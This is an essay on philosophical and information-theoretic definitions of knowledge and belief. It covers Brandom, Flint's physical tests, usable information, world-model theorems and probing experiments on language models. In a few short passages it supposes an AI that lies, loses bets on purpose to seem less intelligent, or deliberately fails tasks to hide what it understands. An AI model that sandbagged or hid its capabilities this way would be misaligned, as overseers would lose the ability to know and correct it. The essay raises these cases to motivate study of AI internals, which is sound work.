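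Brandom himself gives externalists their best example in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). An expert on Central American pottery can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them. She doesn't know how she does it and doubts that she is reliable, so she insists on microscopic and chemical tests before reporting a result. Her colleagues have compared her first impressions with the test results and found that she is nearly always right. When she looks at a fragment and correctly believes that it is Toltec, they can say that she knows this before any tests are done, although she can't give a good reason for her belief and wouldn't claim to know.

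If this is right, people don't always need reasons to turn a true belief into knowledge. Brandom accepts that such cases are possible, and he also allows people to credit someone with an entitlement to a belief because they judge its source to be reliable. The colleagues then do the reasoning, inferring that the fragment is Toltec from the fact that the expert thinks so. But she was just as accurate before they checked, so it seems more natural to say they discovered that she knew. Her own doubts matter more, because if she had strong evidence that her first impressions were usually wrong, many people would no longer call them knowledge, even if the evidence was misleading. In Brandom's example, though, she is only being cautious.

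Brandom's fallback position is that cases like the expert's must be exceptional. We can imagine a community whose members form beliefs only when they think they have reasons, but he doubts that we can make sense of one whose members never have any reasons to offer. Zalabardo replies that having a reason isn't the same as having a good one. If my neighbor tells me that the postman has come, I can offer that as my reason for believing it. But if my neighbor is a compulsive liar who told the truth this time only by mistake, my reason doesn't turn my true belief into knowledge. Even if nearly all beliefs come with a reason, many of the reasons could be bad, and reliability could still explain why some of those beliefs are knowledge.

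Zalabardo's reply succeeds, but as he says, it doesn't address the argument about parrots and thermometers. That argument is about what makes a state a belief, and the pottery expert's case doesn't bear on that question. She has mastered the concept of Toltec pottery and can draw many conclusions from the claim that a fragment is Toltec, even though she has no reason for believing it. The parrot can't use "that's red" as a reason for anything.

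The objection therefore excludes the frost sensor and the controller, but not machines in general. Suppose a greenhouse system concludes from an alarm that there is frost, infers that the outdoor pipes are at risk, and withdraws both conclusions when a working thermometer beside the sensor reads 8 degrees. It uses "there is frost" as both a conclusion and a premise, which the parrot can't do. Brandom could still deny that the system understands frost or commits itself to anything, but he would need a different reason, because the system does draw inferences.

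## Four attempts to define knowledge in purely physical terms

To ask whether a frost sensor or a pottery expert knows something, we first have to pick out the knower and decide which of its states is the signal or the belief. Alex Flint (2021) tried to define knowledge without that step in a sequence of posts called *The accumulation of knowledge*. Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to one corner and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks how we could test the claim with only a physical description of the container, which doesn't label anything as an agent, a computer or a belief.

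Flint asked because engineers often don't understand how the AI systems they train work. If a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, Flint would want to know, and might switch it off. Questioning the machine or offering it bets wouldn't reliably reveal what it knew, because it could lie, or lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent. He therefore wanted to find out by examining its internals. Bayes' rule is little help with this because it describes how to build a system with sensible credences, and Flint needed a way to find the credences in a system that already exists.

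In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint set two main requirements for a definition of knowledge. It should count anything that steers the future towards a goal as accumulating knowledge, and it shouldn't take agents or computers for granted. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

### Resemblance

The simplest proposal is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings. For example, as a ship's crew draws a coastline on paper, the drawing gradually gets closer to the shape of the shore. We could measure the resemblance by converting a map and an aerial photograph of the same area to shades of grey and comparing them point by point. The map resembles the land to the extent that the shade at a point on the map helps us predict the shade at the same point in the photograph.

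But suppose the crew stores the map as a file on a computer. The file contains the same knowledge as the paper, yet the electric charges in the computer's memory aren't laid out like a coast. They match the coast only under some rule for decoding them, and we couldn't discover that rule from a single snapshot of the memory. Nor can we allow any rule whatever, because with a complicated enough rule we could make almost any large object match the coast. (Structural accounts of representation face the same problem of choosing a mapping.)

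### Mutual information

We don't need a decoding rule if we compare many cases instead of one. Mutual information is the average number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that we remove by learning another. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and record its position, and we run this many times with the object in different places. No matter how the computer stores the position, its final physical state will vary with where the object was, so the mutual information between the computer and the rest of the container rises.

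For the frost sensor we can calculate the figure exactly:

mutual information = H(frost) − H(frost | sensor),

where H(frost) is our uncertainty about frost before we check the sensor and H(frost | sensor) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If something has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Frost comes on 10% of nights, so we start with 0.47 bits. The alarm sounds on 14% of nights and puts the probability of frost at 0.679, which leaves 0.91 bits of uncertainty. The sensor is silent on the other 86%, and silence puts the probability at about 0.006, which leaves 0.05 bits. The average is 0.14 × 0.91 + 0.86 × 0.05, or 0.17 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.47 − 0.17, or 0.30 bits, nearly two-thirds of the most that any sensor could provide.

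All of this reduction comes from nights when the alarm stays silent. An alarm leaves us less certain than before, because we began fairly confident that there would be no frost. The measure also gives the right result for a jammed sensor, which has zero mutual information with the weather.

However, the figure of 0.30 bits describes the sensor's behavior over many nights, so it is the same whether tonight's alarm is true or false. It would also be the same for a sensor wired backwards, which sounds whenever ours is silent. A controller using the backwards sensor would heat the greenhouse on mild nights and let the seedlings freeze. Like the sensor's degree of belief, the figure also depends on how common frost is. Where frost comes on 1% of nights, it would be only about 0.04 bits. Anyone who uses this measure therefore has to choose a probability distribution, much as the robot designers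 had to choose which runs to include.

Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth strikes the rock, and each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. The rock's microscopic state therefore comes to have a great deal of mutual information with human affairs, but the rock doesn't know anything about people. The same is true of the computer's case inside the container, because the light that enters the camera also strikes the case and leaves traces of the object there.

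One commenter doubted that the case has so much information. If you combine a message with a random key of the same length, you can't learn anything about the message from the result without the key. Similarly, the other light that struck the case may hide the traces of the object if we know nothing about that light. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect. But the other light would have to be perfectly random to hide the traces completely, and Flint needs only a rock that has more information than we would want to call knowledge.

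Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram has learned something about itself. But any object's mutual information with itself is its own entropy, the total uncertainty about its state, and drawing the diagram need not change the processor. By this measure, a rock is already a perfect map of itself. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but must also be useful and accessible.

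### Digital abstraction layers

To exclude inaccessible traces, Flint next counted only the information in a "digital abstraction layer", which sorts a system's exact physical states into groups such that the current group is enough to predict the next one. For example, the electrons in a memory cell can have a vast number of arrangements, but to predict what the computer will do next, we need only its inputs and whether each cell is a 0 or a 1. On this proposal, knowledge is mutual information between the groups in some region and the exact state of the whole system. The computer's memory has such groups, but the disturbed electrons in its case presumably don't.

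Flint hoped this definition would allow for self-knowledge too. But one reader noticed that the exact state of a system determines which group it is in, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the groups. A computer that filled its blank memory with random digits would therefore count as gaining knowledge. We could prevent this by comparing the memory only with things outside the computer, but then the definition would again exclude self-knowledge.

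Flint's own counterexample is a video camera that records everything. The recording has far more mutual information with the world than a person's memory does. The person forgets most of what they see but can build models and act on them. Flint would be mildly concerned if his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, and much more concerned if it was deriving models of human psychology from that data.

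A theorem called the data processing inequality explains why no adjustment of this kind will work. If X is some stored data, Y is anything outside it, and t is any computation on the data, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Thinking about old observations cannot increase the system's mutual information with the world, and discarding the observations afterwards usually reduces it. This is a more serious problem than the rock example, because much of what people and machines learn comes from working on data they already have.

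### Knowledge as an effect on action

Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), starts from what knowledge does. Its example is a computer-driven go-kart that uses a camera to judge the next bend and plans its steering in advance. If we froze the world as the go-kart entered a right turn and substituted a left turn, it would drive badly, and worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it had already planned its steering for a right turn. A simpler go-kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, would do as well after the substitution as before.

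Flint generalizes this into a test. We let a system run in one environment, "kidnap" it into another, and compare its performance there with what it would have been if it had started there. We can write this as

knowledge = average of (performance from the start − performance after kidnapping),

where the average is over many environments similar to the original one. The test solves the problem of the video camera. If we add a hard drive to the simple go-kart and record all of its sensor data, it has more mutual information with the track than the planning go-kart, but it still drives in the same way, so its score is still zero.

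Oddly, under this definition, knowledge makes a system less adaptable. Flint describes a computer that has enough power to send one message to a satellite. As it narrows down the satellite's position, its chance of success falls for every position except those it considers likely. Similarly, someone who grew up without technology and then learns to use a search engine will do much better in the actual world, but worse in possible worlds where search engines give false answers.

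The frost controller scores zero because, if we moved it from a frosty night to a mild one, it would respond to the new signal immediately. A controller that warmed the soil in the afternoon, based on the week's temperatures, would get a positive score.

In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew makes an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nobody's actions depend on the map, so the test detects no knowledge. Yet it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on the ship, since we could have boarded it and watched the crew drawing the map.

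The test also seems to count some things that aren't knowledge. A leather shoe that has molded itself to one person's foot will fit a second person worse than if the second person had worn it from the start, but the shoe doesn't know anything about feet. The test also misses general knowledge. A go-kart that had learned how friction works would lose nothing by moving to another track, because friction works the same way there. To detect this knowledge, we would have to move the go-kart to a world with different physics.

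One reader saw no problem with the ship, which had acquired information and then lost it. But Flint wanted to know whether his vacuum cleaner had a model of human psychology before it acted on the model, so a definition that applies only after it acts would be of little use to him. Another commenter suggested thinking of an agent as choosing an action for every possible state of the world. An agent that lacks information has to choose the same action in states it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. A note that identifies the iron removes this constraint, whether or not the smith uses the note.

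This definition makes knowledge depend on what an agent could do, so the crew has knowledge until the ship sinks. It is close to the definition in terms of local states. But the go-kart with the hard drive is a problem again, because its recordings differ from track to track and it could in principle steer by them, even though nothing in it can analyze them.

### Rocks and readers

Some readers thought Flint had given up mutual information too easily. A commenter on his opening post accepted that the rock knows about human affairs if we describe it as a quantum object. If we describe it as an ordinary object, it knows only about things like its chemical composition and largest fractures.

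This is consistent, but it gives up the distinction Flint needed. If anything that light has touched knows about its surroundings, the vacuum cleaner knew something about its owner before its training began, and the owner still can't tell whether to switch it off. Another reader proposed starting with mutual information and adding conditions for more demanding kinds of knowledge, such as that the information helps the object achieve a goal. This is reasonable, but the added conditions would then have to draw the distinction that Flint's definitions failed to draw.

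Others argued that knowledge is always relative to an interpreter or a goal. One commenter pointed out that we regard the ship's map as knowledge, even if the ship sinks, because we expect people in the area to be able to read maps. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal but thought that some objective difference must remain. Suppose an alien artifact lands on Earth carrying a theory of spaceship design, written so that any intelligent species could work it out. Surely it differs from an ordinary rock in some way that doesn't depend on us. That difference can't just be that someone could derive the theory from the artifact, because a superintelligence might be able to derive chemistry from a rock.

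But something can be both relative and objective. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on the organism and the dose, but it is still a fact about the substance that a small amount will kill a dog. Similarly, it could be a fact about the alien artifact that many kinds of reader, with modest abilities, could use it for many purposes. Very few readers could use the traces of human history in the rock for anything. To make this precise, we need a way to measure how hard it is to extract information.

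### An encrypted frost log

Suppose a perfect sensor records whether there was frost on each of 1,000 nights. If the nights are independent, the uncertainty about the weather is 1,000 × 0.469, or 469 bits, and the log has 469 bits of mutual information with the weather. The grower then encrypts the log with an RSA public key, which anyone can use to encrypt files. Decrypting the log in a reasonable time requires a private key that the grower keeps secret, but a thief with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one. The encrypted file and the public key together still determine the log completely, so they also have 469 bits of mutual information with the weather.

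Chloe Thompson, a commenter on Flint's post, tried to measure accessibility with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given r as input. Thompson proposed that the knowledge about x in a region with state r is

K(x) − K(x|r).

If r is a good map, a short program can read x from it, so K(x|r) is small and the difference is large. Thompson soon withdrew the proposal after realizing that it measures a program's length and not its running time. In our example, a program that tries every possible factor of the public key needs only a few lines of code, though with a long key it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The encrypted log would therefore count as having nearly as much knowledge as the original. Thompson also found that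 this measure is, on average, close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

Another problem is that the proposal counts a map as containing knowledge of where an object is buried even if someone put a dot on it at random and happened to mark the right spot. Thompson considered this an advantage, because it lets us assess an inscription from outer space without knowing who made it. But the dot is right only by chance, like Russell's stopped clock, and we don't call that knowledge.

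Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader instead of the program's length. They begin with a set V of predictors, which are the methods the reader is able to use. Each predictor takes some data X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y) is the corresponding figure when the predictors have no data. The usable information from X to Y is

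I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a thief who can use only fast programs and doesn't have the private key, the encrypted log has almost no usable information about the weather. After decryption, the same thief could use all 469 bits. So computation can create usable information, but it can't create mutual information, because of the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to image recognition. The features a neural network calculates from an image can't have more mutual information with the image's label than the pixels have, but they can make the label much easier to predict.

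Usable information can also be very low without any secrecy. Suppose a sensor reports over two wires, each of which is on half the time at random, and the wires differ when there is an alarm. A device that can only add up weighted signals from the wires gets no usable information about frost, while a device that can check whether they differ gets 0.30 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, where a representation can contain a lot of information in a form that later parts of the system can't use.

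This is the best reply to Flint because it explains what the video camera lacks. A vacuum cleaner that stores recordings of its owner but can't analyze them has little usable information about human psychology. If it derives a model from the recordings, its usable information increases even though it has observed nothing new. The information in the ship's map is usable even if nobody uses it, while no ordinary reader could use the traces in the rock.

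The drawback is that we have to choose V, and the result depends heavily on our choice. A program with the private key written into it decrypts the log quickly, so if V included that program, all 469 bits would be usable. We can leave it out of V for the thief, who doesn't have it, but the grower does. For the vacuum cleaner, the natural choice is the set of predictions that the rest of the machine could make from its memory. To specify that set, we must already know which part is the memory and which parts read it. This violates Flint's requirement that the definition assume nothing about the system's structure, though an engineer examining a vacuum cleaner could probably accept that.

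Flint had another objection to treating easily readable information as knowledge. If he carved the Moon's position into wood every night, the marks would be very easy to read but much less useful than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. Usable information can account for some of this difference, because the marks help predict little besides the Moon, while the textbook helps predict many things. But we have to measure usable information separately for each thing being predicted.

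*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that doesn't require choosing a subject in advance. The paper divides the information in data into a part that looks random to an observer with limited computing power and a part with structure that the observer can learn. It calls the amount of structure "epiplexity". A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data, plot its prediction error during training, and take the area under the curve above the final error. Random digits contain nothing to learn, so the area is close to zero. The measure also accounts for what was learned by AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at board games using only the rules and games against itself. By traditional measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method are both short.

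Epiplexity distinguishes a textbook from noise, but it doesn't depend on whether the textbook is true. A long, consistent series of novels about an imaginary world could have a lot of learnable structure. To count as knowledge, the structure would also have to be usable for predicting something real.

### Whether correspondence is too common to matter

Flint later concluded that knowledge can't consist in a correspondence between map and territory, because correspondences are everywhere. He wrote that the hairs on your head surely correspond to your surroundings in more detail than any mental model you could put into words. He still accepted that some beliefs are more accurate than others, and that there is more to find out about knowledge as a physical phenomenon. He thought that knowledge involves organizing evidence into a form useful for planning towards many different goals, but he had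 no physical account of that form.

Flint's examples show that correlation isn't enough for knowledge, but they don't refute the correspondence theory of truth. A hair can't be true or false, however closely its state depends on the light, because it doesn't represent the room as being any particular way. Flint was looking for a physical relation that knowledge has and rocks lack, whereas the correspondence theory is about what makes a belief true.

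*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, a post that refers to Flint's sequence, objects to the correspondence theory. It argues that we can't check how well a map fits without assuming that there is a territory, and that we have to assume this before we have any criterion of truth. Like the objection that we can compare maps only with other maps, this concerns how we check beliefs, not what makes them true. A comment on the post gives debugging as a modest example of the distinction's usefulness, since it often helps to look for a difference between how you think the program works and how it does work.

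### What a general agent must contain

Flint starts with a physical region and tries to define when it contains knowledge. Another approach is to infer what a system must have learned from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal representation of the world. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior could therefore come from reacting to it without any internal representation, as the simple go-kart does.

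By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, that is, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each other state. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. This excludes anything irreversible, such as the death of a seedling.
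- The agent observes the state of the environment completely.
- The agent's choices follow a fixed rule, called a policy, which gives one definite action for each goal and each history of events.
- For every goal that consists of up to n steps in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Given these assumptions, anyone who can consult the policy can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

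√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For instance, if P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The model must become more accurate as the agent achieves longer goals or fails less often, though it can still miss rare events.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a greenhouse robot has a button that opens a sticky vent on 70% of attempts, and we want to find this figure from the robot's policy. We give it the goal of either turning left first and then having the vent open at most 50 times in 100 attempts, or turning right first and then having it open more than 50 times. A competent robot turns right, because more than 50 openings is much more likely. If we change 50 to 90, it turns left. By trying different numbers, we find that it switches at about 70, which gives us the probability without the robot having to report what it believes.

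Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents didn't meet the last assumption, since each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which decreased as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Our frost controller has a single response to a single signal, so the theorem gives no reason to think it contains a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues also point out that the "model" in an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, can be a policy of doing the same thing in every state. That theorem is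 supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, but a heater that is always on could count as a model in this sense.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the theorem still holds when the agent can't observe everything and when it chooses some actions at random, though the policy of an agent that does so gives a less accurate model. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

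These theorems partly meet Flint's requirement that anything with enough power over the future should count as having knowledge. The model is also much easier to extract than the traces in a rock, since a simple procedure recovers it from the agent's choices. But Richens and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. A policy could contain the probabilities only in the sense that an outsider can calculate them from it.

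The theorems also assume the division between agent and environment that Flint hoped to avoid, and the procedure depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals it is given. A vacuum cleaner that wanted to hide its understanding of people could deliberately fail the tasks that would reveal it. It would then violate the assumption about success, and its choices might yield a poor model or none, whatever its internal states contained.

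## What experiments on language models show about belief and knowledge

Language models are relatively easy to search for hidden knowledge because researchers can record all of a model's internal states, change them and run it again. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They then turn this "base" model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's preferences among its answers (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Nobody assigns meanings to the model's internal states during training, so its designers can't simply tell us what it believes.

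### Tracking a hidden process

Small language models can keep a running Bayesian posterior about something they never observe directly, but the evidence that large models do this with ordinary text is much weaker.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated strings of symbols from a known process, then trained a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, to predict them. Their simplest example is a process that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows this pattern but joins at an unknown point should give each of the three stages a credence of 1/3. Suppose the first digit they see is a 1. The fixed-1 stage was certain to print a 1 and the random stage had a 1/2 chance of doing so, so Bayes' rule gives odds of 2 to 1 that it was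 the fixed 1. If the next digit is also a 1, the observer knows which stage the process has reached, because only the fixed 1 followed by a random 1 can produce two in a row.

In general, let η be the observer's list of credences, and let T(x) be a table of the probabilities of printing x while moving from each stage to each other stage. After seeing x, the new list is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

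Three credences that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For some processes, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one of these processes, recorded the 64 numbers that make up its internal state in the last layer, and used linear regression to estimate the ideal credences from them. The estimates reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which credences went with which string.

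Shai and colleagues found evidence that the network stores more than its prediction of the next symbol, although training rewards only that prediction. They could test this because different credences can give the same prediction. For example, our observer should give the next digit an even chance of being a 1 both before seeing any digits and after seeing "10", but only in the second case does the observer know that the random digit isn't due. In a process with many such cases, distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal credences (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between the ideal predictions (R² = 0.31).

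The frost sensor's "degree of belief" of 0.679 existed only in the modeller's calculation, whereas a simple formula recovers the transformer's credences from numbers in its internal state.

Later work examined how accurate these posteriors are and how networks compute them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) used tasks that had a known posterior and that no network could memorize. Small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact answer, while simpler networks of the same capacity were worse by orders of magnitude. According to *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), transformers carry out a partial version of the calculation in parallel, within the limits of their architecture, instead of updating one symbol at a time as the formula does.

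Transformers also seem to avoid tracking the enormous number of probabilities that an exact Bayesian may need. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their states takes 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The network's internal states settled into about 10 dimensions. Networks started out by tracking the processes separately even when the processes were not fully separable and doing so made their predictions worse. They added dimensions only later in training.

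All these experiments used artificial symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language. A Google model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal state in one of eight directions at each token. The direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to one of its two neighbors on a ring. An ideal observer who knew the writer's probabilities could identify the current direction 76% of the time. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone, and a probe could identify the direction from its internal states 58% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. (A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates some quantity from a model's internal state.)

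Much of this success may just reflect the network recognizing the current direction from recent words. Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. The probe fitted the ideal credences almost as well in this network (R² = 0.41, against 0.49 in the first). The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the first network did use the order of the ring to update, but that the effect was modest.

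Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so researchers studying large models trained on it have to search for credences without knowing what they are about. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, found 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape. In five groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of the three random comparison groups passed this test in the reported figures, though according to a caption one did. Only one of the five groups, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, showed an effect when Levinson altered the model's internal state. Its score for changing the model's output as expected was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.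 *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports structured posteriors in ordinary base models, but only for numerical tasks.

### Updating on evidence

A model can contain something like a posterior without acting on it. The most detailed test of whether models contain one and act on it is a 2026 study of models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained for *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). In their task, an assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user prefers. The user gives each feature a fixed weight and always picks the flight with the highest total. The assistant doesn't know the weights but can learn about them over five rounds. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for each possible weight, updates it after every choice, and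 recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, and another on the user's actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, mainly using versions of Gemma-2 9B. The first copy agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. Before this training, the model did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

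The first copy's mistakes are better evidence than its higher rate of agreement with the ideal assistant, which is expected because it learned from that assistant. When the first copy disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. The first copy was also more likely to be uncertain when the ideal assistant was (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the other copy). The order of the evidence did not affect either copy, which is what Bayes' rule requires.

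Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for beliefs about the user inside the models. Probes could recover something close to the ideal posterior from both copies, though more accurately from the first. To test whether the models used this information, they averaged the internal states from 500 conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended this average into the model's state during other conversations. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would change after the same shift in belief. The first copy passed this test 77% of the time and the second 52%, which is about what chance would give.

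In another test, the researchers put the beliefs that the probes had found into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight. The first copy's agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, but the second copy's rose from 69% to 78%, so the second copy had useful information about the user that it wasn't acting on. On most accounts of belief, some of what the probe found in the second copy was therefore information but not belief.

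The first copy isn't fully Bayesian either. Changing its state at a single token and layer had no effect; the change had to cover about thirty tokens across eight layers. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. If the model has a belief about the user, that belief is spread across many tokens and layers.

The earlier evidence from models without special training was less favorable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how models learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose someone has seen 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin and thinks the next toss has a 60% chance of landing heads. They should say the same about the toss after that, and about the hundredth toss from now. Imagining the tosses in between can't change the answer on average, because imagined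 tosses aren't evidence. In symbols,

P(next toss is heads | data) = P(kth toss from now is heads | data) for every k.

Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian must satisfy it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues gave models a list of results, let them continue it many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses drifted more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease.

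The researchers concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian. That is right if "Bayesian" means treating the data as independent draws from a fixed source. But any system that predicts one symbol at a time implicitly assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and each of its predictions follows from those probabilities. If a model expects long runs of text to change character, its predictions could therefore drift and still be coherent. They would still be wrong for coin flips, and a drug company that used the model to simulate missing patients would get misleading results.

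These models are all several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Together with the later work, the failures suggest that transformers can learn to update almost perfectly on narrow tasks, but that training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Stated confidence

A chatbot that is asked how sure it is will usually give a number, and we can check whether claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. It is less clear whether the number is the model's credence. Millière and Buckner summarize an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025) that all three common ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable:

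- If we ask for a number, the reply is partly a product of chance, because models choose their words at random from a range of likely ones.
- If we ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on settings such as the "temperature", with which users control how random the choice of words is.
- If we read off the probability that the model assigns to its answer, we get the probability of certain words, not of the claim they express.

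For example, a model might answer the same question with "yes" with probability 0.5 and "there was frost" with probability 0.3. Both answers express the same belief, as would many others.

These are good reasons not to identify any of the three numbers with a credence. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on the numbers, because we can score a forecast without settling what mental state it expresses. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated, and that the further training that made it a chatbot worsened their calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Katherine Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence chatbots of that time stated in words was usually better calibrated than their word probabilities.

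Neither result can be assumed to hold for current models, because calibration can change with each round of training. The flight experiments of 2026 gave an indirect sign of overconfidence. Even the copy that had learned from the ideal assistant put more probability on its top-ranked flight than the ideal assistant did, though this comparison depends on a setting the researchers chose. Anyone who wants to rely on a current model's stated confidence should score it on questions similar to their own, as Brier did with weather forecasters.

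### Five definitions of knowledge for language models

Researchers who say that a language model "knows" a fact have often meant only that it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, therefore restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

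| Definition | What the model needs in order to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it and has a justification, such as a sound explanation | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
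| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Useful prediction | The model probably has coherent true beliefs about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The third definition is supposed to represent Williamson's view that we can't analyze knowledge into simpler parts. It doesn't represent his view very well, because he holds that only truths can be known, and a knowledge bank could contain falsehoods. The low support for the definition is therefore little evidence for or against Williamson's own view.

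Fierro and colleagues illustrate their tests by asking whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. Its answers included that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two claims together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't meet the first definition. It meets the second because, when prompted to reason step by step, it produced a correct explanation of why platypuses count as mammals despite their unusual features. It also meets the last, which allows exceptions, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs usually leads to correct predictions.

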